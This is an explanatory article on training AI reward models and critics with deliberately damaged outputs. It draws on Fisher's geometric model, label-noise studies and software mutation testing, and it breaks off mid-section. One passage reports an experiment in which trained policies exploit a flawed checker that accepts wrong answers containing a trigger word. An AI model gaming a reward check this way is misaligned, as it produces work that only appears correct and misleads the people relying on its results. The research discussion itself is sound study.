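# Training AI on deliberately damaged outputs when no capable judge is available

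## What does it mean to train on damaged outputs?

Training on damaged outputs is a way to make training data for AI models without asking anyone to judge how good an output is. A person or program takes an existing output, such as an essay, a proof or a piece of code, changes it in a way meant to make it worse, and keeps both versions with a record of the change. The record shows which version is probably worse, and usually where the flaw is, and models can learn from that information.

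Software testers have planted faults in working programs since the 1970s, a practice called mutation testing. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024) described a version for language models, in which someone introduces a flaw into a response of unknown quality. The altered copy, which Leike called a "tamper", is most likely worse than the original, so the two together make a labelled example.

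The policy is the model that produces the outputs and that training should ultimately improve. A judge is a person or model that examines an output and decides how good it is. The corruptor, which may be a person, a program or another model, turns a clean output into a damaged one by adding a flaw, called a planted error. A natural error is one the policy makes while trying to do the task well. A clean output is one the corruptor has not changed, so it can still contain natural errors.

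Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the policy writes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Given 3, 8 and 5, the function returns 8. The corruptor reverses the comparison sign on the fourth line, so that the comparison reads `n < best`. The function then returns 3, the smallest number instead of the largest. A very short script could make this change, without any information about what the function is for, by searching for a comparison sign, reversing it and recording the line number.

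A single edit that damages an output provides three labels: which version is better, where the flaw is, and how to repair it. Each label suits a different kind of training.

### Which version is better: the reward model

The two versions of `largest` form a preference pair: two outputs for the same task, one labelled better than the other. Preference pairs are the usual training data for a reward model, which learns to score outputs. Developers use the scores either to pick the best of several outputs or to train the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce outputs that score well. Here the corruptor supplies the labels, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat assistants, people supply them by comparing outputs.

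The standard way to turn a pair into a training signal comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model takes the difference between two scores and converts it into a probability that the higher-scored item is the better one. The conversion uses the sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

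loss = −log sigmoid(score of better − score of worse)

Suppose an untrained reward model scores the clean function 0.4 and the damaged one 1.4. The difference is −1, which gives a probability of sigmoid(−1), or about 0.27, and a loss of about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. If the scores later become 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2, the probability is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability, so it has dropped from 0.73 to 0.12. Training therefore changes the model much more for pairs in the wrong order than for pairs already in the right order.

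Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. A pair therefore carries no information about whether the better version is good, and the method can start from outputs that nobody has checked. Suppose the task had also required `largest` to return zero for an empty list. The clean version crashes on an empty list, so it contains a natural error. The damaged copy also crashes on an empty list and returns the wrong number the rest of the time, so the label that ranks the clean version higher is still right.

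The label is not always right. If the corruptor had replaced `>` with `>=`, the function would have returned the same answer for every list of whole numbers. A change that is meant to do damage but leaves quality the same is a neutral edit. In the resulting pair, one output is labeled as better even though the two are equally good.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares reward models trained on grade-school mathematics with and without deliberate corruption of the reasoning. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Corrupting symbols raised AUROC from 77% to 85%, while one way of corrupting numbers raised it only to 78%, so the choice of damage mattered. The gain from using the reward model to choose among solutions grew from 8 points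 to 18, but the share of problems solved at the first attempt stayed at 56%. Using agreement on the final answer contributed more to AUROC than damage did, raising it from 62% to 77% before any corruption.

### Where the flaw is and how to mend it: critics and repairs

A critic is a model trained to detect whether an output is flawed, and where. In each training example, the input is the damaged function and the desired response is a criticism such as "the comparison on line 4 is the wrong way round". This label is much more specific than a preference, which only records that one version is worse. The difference is small for six lines of code, but in a program of five thousand lines, a preference doesn't identify the flaw or its location. A person who inserts a flaw can also write the criticism, as OpenAI's trainers did when they added bugs to code written by ChatGPT to train a critic called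 CriticGPT.

However, the corruptor's record covers only the corruptor's own changes. It shows that line 4 is wrong, but not whether the other five lines are right. A critic that pointed out the crash on an empty list would be correct, but a scoring rule that gave credit only for the planted error would count this as a false alarm.

The repair task trains the policy itself, with the damaged function as the input and the clean function as the target. Plain imitation of the target gives no credit for other correct repairs, such as `if best < n`, which would fix the function equally well. The target also keeps any natural errors in the clean output, so the policy directly practises only getting back to that output's level. To do better, it would have to transfer the skill to natural errors, for which no one has a clean version.

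All three kinds of training face that question of carry-over. Corruptors can help by damaging on-policy outputs, those the current policy produces, because the material around the flaw then resembles what the trained model will later process. The flaw itself may still look artificial. Leike's main caveat was that the distribution of tampers matters a lot and is hard to make natural.

### Why look for a substitute for a judge?

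Damaged outputs aren't needed for `largest`, because a programmer can read the function in seconds and running it on 3, 8 and 5 exposes the reversed sign. Running the code is an external check, a test that settles correctness without a judge's opinion. Damaged outputs become worth considering when the work is too long or too expert for the available judges and no external check exists.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024) described how ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as it grew more accurate, which made them harder to spot for the people comparing its responses. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Leike argued that neither hiring better experts nor testing outcomes directly will scale. At some point there are no better experts to hire, and many questions have no outcome that anyone can test, or would want to. One of his examples is whether a person came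 to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models on tasks that skilled people have also attempted. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than those in its original set, along with more open-ended ones. Having people attempt long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 specialist hours and easily cost over a million dollars. METR's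 data also include tasks at which no human succeeded, so METR had to estimate how long a person would need, as ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

Models cannot yet judge some kinds of work well. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

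These findings are about measuring models, but they also matter for training because the same judges would have to supply the labels. They also suggest that the gap is narrower than it first looks. METR's staff could tell that the AI-designed evaluations were not useful, so the problem in that case was the expert time required, not a lack of competence. And where a program can test the answer to a long task, that test can supply the label even if people struggle to judge the answer. The gap remains for long or expert work that has no external check and that few people can assess. Progress there may already be slower. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

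### Two ideas that are easy to confuse with this one

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and moments to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei drew on this observation in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* to argue that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. Wei also listed tasks that are not easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

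Wei's asymmetry compares solving a task with verifying the solution, which someone or something still has to do. Deliberate damage skips verification, so it can produce labels for tasks that are slow to verify. In Wei's essay example, changing the date of the Battle of Waterloo from 1815 to 1825 takes a second and gives a preference pair, the location of the error and its correction, while every other statement in the essay remains unchecked. The corruptor doesn't need to judge the whole output, but has to know at least one change that makes it worse. That is difficult for another of Wei's examples, a novel diet of "Eat only bison and broccoli", which is easy to propose but would take years to test. Replacing the broccoli with lettuce might make the diet worse or better, and the person making the change would not know which.

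The word "corruption" can also cause confusion, because researchers use it for experiments that damage the labels and leave the outputs alone. In the running example, the experimenter would keep both versions of `largest` unchanged and label the one with the reversed sign as better. Researchers usually do this to find out how much labelling error training can tolerate. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference comparisons, and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the result. For a small model, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. For a larger model, it took about 33%.

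*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) works out the simple arithmetic behind such tolerance for reinforcement learning. The policy produces a group of responses to one task, tests score them all, and a single random draw reverses every score in the group with probability p. The expected training signal is then (1 − 2p) times the original. When p is 20%, the expected signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. At 50% it is zero, and above that the policy learns the opposite of what the tests reward. The paper notes that this result depends on the particular rule for reversing scores and does not hold for faulty verifiers in general.

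That caution matters for damaged outputs because their wrong labels are unlikely to be random. Randomly swapped labels partly cancel out over many pairs, but a corruptor repeats the same sort of edit. One that kept changing `>` to `>=` in functions like `largest` would produce a thousand pairs with the same mistaken label, and a reward model trained on them could learn to score code lower for using `>=`.

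## Why is it easier to make an output worse than to judge it?

Good outputs are rare among possible outputs, so most changes to a good one harm it, even if the person making the change understands nothing about the task. This is why the label on a preference pair is usually right. A second reason is that whoever makes a change knows what it was and where, while a judge who receives the finished output has to search for it. The label therefore takes little work to produce and can include the location of the flaw.

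### Most changes to a good output harm it

A random mutation in a well-adapted organism is similarly a blind change to something that already works. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher compared such a mutation to turning the knobs of a microscope at random. If the image is nearly sharp and there are many knobs, this will almost certainly blur it. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) reviews the mathematical version of this idea, now called Fisher's geometric model.

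The model represents an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. One point is the optimum, the best possible combination of traits, and fitness depends only on the distance z from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and is an improvement if it brings the organism closer to the optimum. The model can also describe AI outputs, with an essay or a program as the point and an edit as the mutation.

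The chance of improvement follows from a little geometry. Let θ be the angle between the direction of the edit and the direction straight towards the optimum. After the edit, the squared distance from the optimum is

z² − 2zr cos θ + r²

which is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/(2z). In a space with many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any given one. The value of cos θ is then close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so the chance of improvement is about

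1 − Φ(r√n/(2z))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* measures fitness as minus half the squared distance from the optimum. A random edit of size r, made at distance z from the optimum in n dimensions, then changes fitness by −r²/2 on average, with a standard deviation of rz/√n. An edit helps only if its direction happens to be good enough to outweigh the average harm, which becomes less likely as n grows for the same r and z.

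Take an edit of size 1 in a space of 100 dimensions, so that r√n is 10.

| Distance from the optimum (z) | r√n/(2z) | Chance that the edit improves the output | Chance that the damaged copy is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 5 | less than one in a million | almost 100% |

The label marking the damaged output as worse becomes more reliable as the original outputs improve, whereas a judge tends to become less reliable because the flaws in better outputs are harder to find. This is a large part of the method's appeal for strong models.

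The formula also shows that the label approaches a coin toss, and so becomes worthless, as the output gets worse or the edit gets smaller. For a very poor output, at a distance of 100, the same edit is an improvement 48% of the time. Even in a good output, at a distance of 2, an edit of size 0.1 is an improvement 40% of the time, and one of size 0.01 about 49%.

An edit is also less likely to be an improvement when there are more dimensions. At a distance of 2 from the optimum, an edit of size 1 has an 11% chance of improving the output in 25 dimensions, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. Biologists call this the cost of complexity because it slows the evolution of complex organisms. It helps a corruptor, since an output that can go wrong in many ways is easier to damage reliably.

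Some experimental evidence supports the link between distance and improvement. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* followed bacteria that started with defects of varying severity in the machinery that makes proteins. Populations from three of the founding strains acquired between 5 and 12 mutations specific to that machinery, while those from the other three acquired none. The less fit the founder, the more such mutations its descendants had. This evidence is indirect because the researchers counted the mutations they observed after evolution, not every improvement that was possible.

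### Where text and code depart from the model

Fisher's model assumes a single smooth peak and independent traits. As *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* explains, it also assumes that a mutation has the same effect on traits in any organism. The formula assumes that the edit is in a random direction. Text and code break all these assumptions, but only some of these violations help the corruptor.

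One difference is that text and code consist of separate symbols, which limits how small an edit can be. *Monotonicity of fitness landscapes and mutation rate control* restates Fisher's model for strings of letters, where distance is the number of letters that differ from a target string. Suppose the target has 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, and the current string has 100 of them wrong. Replacing one random letter with a different random letter makes the string worse 90% of the time, because 90% of the letters are already correct. It improves the string only 0.4% of the time, because it has to change one of the wrong letters and pick the right replacement out of 25. In the other 9.6% of cases, it replaces one wrong letter with another and the distance stays the same.

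Even if half the letters in a text were wrong, replacing one at random would make the text worse 50% of the time and better only 2% of the time. Harm is therefore much more likely than improvement, even though the output is poor and the edit is the smallest possible. Reversing a comparison sign in a program is much closer to this case than to Fisher's smooth space. The warning about tiny edits probably applies best to matters of degree, such as the tone of a message or the length of an explanation, where a slight change could help or harm.

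A less welcome difference is that a task can have many equally good answers. Neutral edits are common in code but very rare in Fisher's space, where a random edit almost never ends up at exactly the old distance from the optimum. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of 22 programs, then ran each program's tests. On average, 36.8% of the changes left the program passing all its tests, and the figure was at least 21.2% for every program. Some of these changes may have done damage that the tests missed. Others were harmless because there are many correct ways to write a program. For example, a common sorting method splits a list in two and sorts each part, and it doesn't matter which part is sorted first.

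Schulte and colleagues also found that blind edits sometimes help. They planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed the tests. For eight of the programs, a test they had held back confirmed that at least one variant fixed the planted bug. A program counted even if only one of its 5,000 variants fixed the bug, so improvements could still be very rare.

Edits can also cancel each other out. The function `largest` contains the comparison `n > best`. Changing `>` to `<` breaks the function, and so does swapping `n` and `best`, but making both changes gives `best < n`, which is equivalent to the original. A corruptor therefore can't be sure of doing damage just by making several edits.

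Biologists know a stronger version of this, in which two mutations are harmful separately but beneficial together. Such pairs can create several fitness peaks, so an organism may be far from the best design and still lose fitness from nearly any one mutation. Nichol and colleagues cite 15 measured landscapes for drug resistance, all but one of which had multiple peaks. If programs and arguments are like this, small changes damage a mediocre output more reliably than Fisher's formula suggests. The original `largest` crashes on an empty list, but most small changes to it would still make it worse.

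Finally, a mutation in Fisher's model can shift every trait at once, while most edits to an essay affect only a sentence or two. Whether an edit does harm therefore depends more on the quality of the part it changes than on the quality of the whole essay. Changing the date of Waterloo makes even a poor essay worse if the original date was right. If it was already wrong, replacing it with another wrong date probably makes the essay no better or worse.

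### The corruptor knows where the flaw is

If an argument has 200 steps and fails when any of them is wrong, someone can damage it by understanding one step well enough to break it, but a judge has to check all 200 to confirm that it is sound. A judge who assesses each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of getting through a sound argument without a false alarm.

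Medical journals have measured how hard it is for experts to find flaws. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and two colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to a BMJ editorial, no reviewer found more than five of the weaknesses, and 16% found none. The trial tested whether reviewers did better if they didn't know the authors' names or had to sign their reports, and neither made a difference.

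A larger trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, then sent the papers in turn to 607 BMJ reviewers. The reviewers found on average 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers had only a slight effect. In *Peer review*, the journal's former editor Smith (2006) wrote of both sets of experiments that nobody ever spotted all the errors.

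These averages may understate what the reviewers noticed. One reviewer later wrote to Times Higher Education that the paper had seemed so bad that the review listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more on request. A reviewer who stops there hasn't necessarily missed the other errors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who stopped for that reason would have recommended rejection, and Schroter and colleagues found that the reviewers who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper identified its biased randomisation, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

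The reviewers also saw only one version of each paper. With the original beside it, they could have found every change in minutes and spent their time deciding which version was better. So the experiments show how hard it is to find the changes, more than how hard it is to choose between two nearly identical versions. Raters in ordinary RLHF can rarely find flaws this way, because the two responses usually differ in almost every sentence.

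Planting the errors still took expertise, because whoever inserted them had to know what counts as a flaw in a medical study. But that person only needed to understand eight or fourteen points well, while a reviewer had to consider everything in the paper. The person inserting errors can also be mistaken about whether a change did harm, so some labels will be wrong.

### How many wrong labels can training tolerate?

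Training can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. *Aligning to Illusions* swapped up to half the labels in 160,800 training pairs from a collection of human preferences, then tested the reward model on 8,552 other pairs with unswapped labels. The table shows the drop in the share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
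|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

At a 30% swap rate, the smaller of the two models still ordered more than 61% of the pairs correctly, and at 50% it did no better than chance. The paper estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already noise, so the model may tolerate more noise than the swap rates suggest.

A short calculation explains why accuracy holds up while the gap between scores shrinks. Suppose people would prefer the better output of a pair with probability p, and a random error reverses each label with probability ε. The share of labels that favour the better output is then

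1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If p is 90% and ε is 30%, the share is 66%. The better output still wins most of the time, so a reward model that fits the labels still ranks it higher. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap shrinks by more than two-thirds, from about 2.2 at 90% to about 0.66 at 66%.

The loss matters in practice before accuracy falls to chance. *Aligning to Illusions* also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of choosing fell as the swap rate rose, and was effectively zero at 50%. The scores that the damaged models gave their own choices did not reveal this, because they kept rising as the number of responses grew. The damaged models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.29 when 30% of the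 labels were wrong, compared with 0.16 for the clean model.

Results from other models are similar. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model after replacing some of its labels with random ones. The model scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench with a quarter of the labels replaced and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them replaced. Replacing labels with random ones is milder than swapping them, because a random label is sometimes right. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, and performance still improved with model size along the same curve, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the errors to average out.

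Developers can correct for random errors if they know the error rate, ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to do this in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The corrected loss subtracts the expected contribution of the reversed labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. The correction is impossible when ε is 50%, because the divisor is zero. A developer could estimate ε for a corruptor by having experts check a sample of its edits, although this requires a little of the judging that the method was meant to avoid.

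All of this assumes that errors are spread evenly across pairs, or at least that no group of pairs is mostly mislabelled. Suppose a corruptor damages essays by deleting a paragraph. This harms a tight essay but usually improves a padded one. If one essay in ten is padded, about 10% of the labels are wrong, which would be tolerable by the standards above if the errors were spread evenly. But they are concentrated in the padded essays, where nearly every label favours the longer version. A reward model that can tell padded essays from tight ones will learn to prefer the padding. The labels have to be right more than half the time within every kind of pair the model can distinguish, and a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that.

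Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested something close to this example. They trained a language model on preference data in which they had reversed some labels, either at random or to favor shorter responses. They compared plain DPO with several alternatives, including one designed for noisy labels. When they reversed at least 20% of the labels to favor shorter responses, the method designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO, so a correction that assumes the wrong kind of error can evidently be worse than no correction.

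The contrast is sharpest in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to exploit wrong labels. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with an automatic checker that accepted wrong answers if they met a certain condition, such as a trigger involving the word "python". When the checker made this mistake every time, training collapsed. When it made the mistake 80% of the time, training was very slow but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the mistake, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. A likely explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger got the same reward as a right one when the checker always made the mistake, but only half as much on average when it did so half the time, so solving the problem again brought more reward.

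The harm from errors also depends on which pairs they affect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a method for finding suspicious labels detected nearly all blatant errors, but no method could undo errors on close calls. This may be because blatant errors conflict with what a model has learned from other pairs and subtle ones do not.

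The swapping experiment is less alarming for damaged outputs than it sounds, because it reversed every one of the closest pairs. Fisher's formula also puts most of the wrong labels on small edits, where the two outputs are close in quality. But under his assumptions a random edit is never more likely to help than to harm, so even the labels on tiny edits are right at least half the time. The errors in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* followed the same pattern. They came from the Bradley-Terry model, in which close pairs are the most likely to be mislabeled but are still labeled correctly more often than not.

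Not every systematic error is harmful. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted the ratings uniformly instead of randomising them, performance barely changed, presumably because a shift that affects both outputs leaves the comparison between them unchanged. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so errors in human labels cluster too. The corruptor errors to worry about are those it repeats in the same direction, whether from a habit such as deleting paragraphs or from a false belief it shares with the policy. To find them, a developer would have to check a sample of each kind of edit separately, because a rare kind that is always wrong looks much like scattered noise in a sample of the whole collection.

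## What has software testing learned from planting faults?

Nobody knows all the faults in a large program, so nobody can directly measure what share of them a set of tests would catch. Testers can instead plant faults, which gives them a complete list to measure the tests against. They have had about fifty years to find out how well planted faults stand in for real ones. Unlike someone damaging an essay, they can also run the program to see whether a change made any difference.

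### How mutation testing works

A tester starts with a program that passes all its tests and makes many copies, called mutants, each with one small change. Simple rules generate the changes, such as replacing a constant, swapping one operator for another or deleting a statement. The tester then runs the tests on every mutant. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants caught.

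Here are five mutants of the function `largest`, with three tests that the tester adds one at a time: `[8, 3, 5]`, then `[3, 8, 5]`, then `[7]`.

| Change | What the mutant returns | First test to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `n > best` becomes `n < best` | the smallest number | 8, 3, 5 |
| `n > best` becomes `n != best` | the last number | 8, 3, 5 |
| `best = n` becomes `pass` (do nothing) | the first number | 3, 8, 5 |
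| `numbers[0]` becomes `numbers[1]` | the largest number, but it crashes on a list of one | 7 |
| `n > best` becomes `n >= best` | the largest number | none |

The first test alone catches two of the five mutants, a score of 40%. It misses the third mutant because the largest number comes first in the list, so a function that always returned the first number would pass. The second test fixes that weakness and raises the score to 60%, and the third test raises it to 80%.

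The score measures the quality of the tests, not the program. In model training, the tests correspond to the critic. Planted faults can therefore measure a critic as well as train one, provided that critics that catch more planted faults also tend to catch more real ones.

### Mutants that no test can catch

The fifth mutant in the table is what testers call an equivalent mutant, the counterpart of a corruptor's neutral edit. When a mutant survives, either the tests are too weak or the change did no damage, and the score does not distinguish the two.

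No algorithm can tell them apart in every case. Suppose a detector could. For any program P, we could write a function that runs P and then returns 1, and a mutant of it that runs P and then returns 2. If P eventually stops, the two functions give different answers. If P runs forever, neither gives an answer, so they are equivalent. The detector would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Many cases are still easy, as `>=` in `largest` is, but someone has to look at them.

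Suppose that 20 of 100 mutants are equivalent, so no test can catch them, and the tests catch 72. The raw score of 72% is too low, because the tests caught 90% of the 80 mutants that could be caught. A common shortcut is to run a much larger pool of tests and treat every mutant they miss as equivalent. If the pool catches 76 mutants, the score becomes 72 out of 76, or 95%. That is too high, because the shortcut also excludes four mutants that could be caught.

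Equivalent mutants matter less when a tester compares two sets of tests on the same mutants, because they lower both scores equally. They are a bigger problem when the tester compares scores across programs, because the share of changes that pass all the tests varies by program, as Schulte and colleagues found.

Someone making preference pairs from code could remove neutral edits by keeping only the mutants that at least one test catches. This filter would also remove any damage too subtle for the tests, which may be the most useful damage to learn from, and it works only where an external check exists.

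### Why small faults might stand in for large ones

Most mutants differ from the original in one place, while real bugs can spread over many lines. Two assumptions are supposed to justify using mutants as substitutes for real bugs despite this difference.

Testing software by planting faults relies partly on the competent programmer assumption. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*, state it for a program P that is supposed to compute a function f. If a competent programmer who understands the task well wrote P, then P is either correct or close to a correct program. Tests that rule out the nearby wrong programs would then rule out most of the mistakes such a programmer makes.

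The other is the coupling effect: tests that uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed this in *Hints on Test Data Selection* and used it to argue that testers can save work. A complex fault usually disturbs the program's behaviour at least as much as a simple one, so a test sensitive enough to detect the simple fault should also detect the complex one.

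Early experiments supported the coupling effect. The tests in *Hints on Test Data Selection* caught all of the more than 22,000 mutants that combined several changes. Offutt (1992) investigated one class of faults in more depth, and every result supported the effect. But these complex faults were combinations of simple ones. A programmer who misunderstands the task may make a mistake that does not resemble any combination of reversed signs and deleted statements. To study such mistakes, researchers had to compare mutants with bugs that people had made by accident.

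### How closely do mutants resemble real bugs?

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, made that comparison on Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. The program came with 38 real faults that people had corrected during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests each, and the median set caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults.

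They also used seven much smaller programs, in which ten people had earlier planted faults by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible. The tests caught far more of the mutants than of the hand-planted faults, with an average gap of 22 percentage points and a gap of 34 for one program. Selection explains part of the gap, because the people who assembled the collection had discarded about 38% of the candidate faults that too many tests caught and another 18% that were too hard to catch. Still, the result suggests that asking a corruptor to be realistic may not be enough, since the mechanical changes matched the difficulty of real faults better than the carefully written ones did. The evidence is thin, though, because only Space had real faults.

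Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used a much larger sample of 357 real faults from five Java programs. When programmers fix a bug, they often add or strengthen a test so that the bug can't return unnoticed. For each fault, the researchers checked whether the new test also caught a mutant that the old tests had missed. If it did, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant, meaning that a tester who set out to catch the mutant might well have caught the bug.

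By this standard, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant, but the link was often weak. When the new test ran only code that the old tests already ran, it caught just two extra mutants on average, and 40% of such tests caught none.

The 95 uncoupled faults are more informative for someone designing a corruptor. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation rules could cover 32 of them. In one, a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and in another, someone had forgotten to make text safe to insert into a web page. They could see no suitable rule for the other 63. In 37 of these, the algorithm itself was wrong and the programmer had to modify or rewrite it, and in seven, superfluous code needed deleting. Others depended on facts that aren't visible at the point of the change. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero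 by testing whether their product was zero. This looks correct but fails when both numbers are 65,536, because their product is too large for a standard 32-bit integer and comes out as zero.

Small changes to a correct program represent local mistakes well but mistaken approaches badly. The competent programmer assumption holds that faulty programs are close to correct ones, and it fails when a program is built on the wrong algorithm. A language model makes the same kind of error when it writes a fluent solution to a slightly different problem. A corruptor that changes one line at a time would give a critic little practice at finding such errors.

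### Does a higher score mean better tests?

Coupling shows that most real faults resemble some mutant. A tester who relies on the mutation score needs the stronger result that sets of tests with higher scores catch more real bugs. Just and colleagues found that the correlation between a set's score and whether it caught the real fault was usually moderate or strong across thousands of automatically generated sets of tests.

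However, a set of 1,000 tests will generally catch more mutants than a set of 10, and also more real bugs, because it is larger. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for size, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. When the sets varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and real fault detection ranged from 0.35 to 0.75. Among sets of the same size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

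Papadakis and colleagues traced the weakness to irrelevant mutants. They compared the tests that caught each mutant with the tests that caught each real fault, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. Half of the real faults had at least one mutant that scored 0.9 or more. But only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5, so nearly all of the mutation score came from mutants that behaved unlike the real fault. This is partly expected, since there is no reason to expect a mutant in one part of a program to behave like a bug in another.

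Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, replied that the low correlations were partly an artefact. Just was among them, along with three others who had worked on the 2014 study. Their statistical objection is that a set of tests either catches a given fault or doesn't, and a yes-or-no outcome limits how high a correlation can go. If a fraction p of the sets catch the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

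φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the sets catch the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% of them do. Large sets catch many faults almost every time, and then the ceiling is close to zero. For one fault in the Java collection, 91% of the sets containing a tenth of the available tests caught it. The observed correlation of 0.31 looks weak, but the most it could have been was 0.56.

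The results for another fault suggest that size didn't explain the whole correlation. Only one test in the pool could catch this fault, and the correlation was higher among test sets of equal size (0.57 to 0.70) than among sets of varying size (0.39).

Chen and colleagues instead built sets of tests one test at a time, keeping a test only if it caught a new mutant, and compared them with random sets of the same size. The sets chosen with mutants caught more real faults. Early on, though, they did no better than sets chosen by code coverage, the amount of the program that the tests run. The best approach was to add tests until coverage stopped improving and then use mutants to choose the rest. Google works in a similar way. It makes only one mutant per line because tests that catch one mutant in a line usually catch the others too.

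The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Papadakis and colleagues also found that, among test sets of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores were more likely to catch a real fault. The improvement was statistically significant for 60% of the Java faults, where it averaged 11 percentage points, and for 87% of the C faults, where it averaged 46.

Planted faults help testers decide which test to write next, but they may not reliably show how many real bugs the finished tests will catch. If the same holds for models, training a critic on planted errors could make it better at finding natural ones, even though its success rate on planted errors would be a poor predictor of its success rate on natural ones.

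### Estimating how many faults remain

An older use of planted faults depends entirely on that second, weaker kind of inference. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed error seeding, which borrows a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of the next catch has marks. The planted faults in software correspond to the marked fish.

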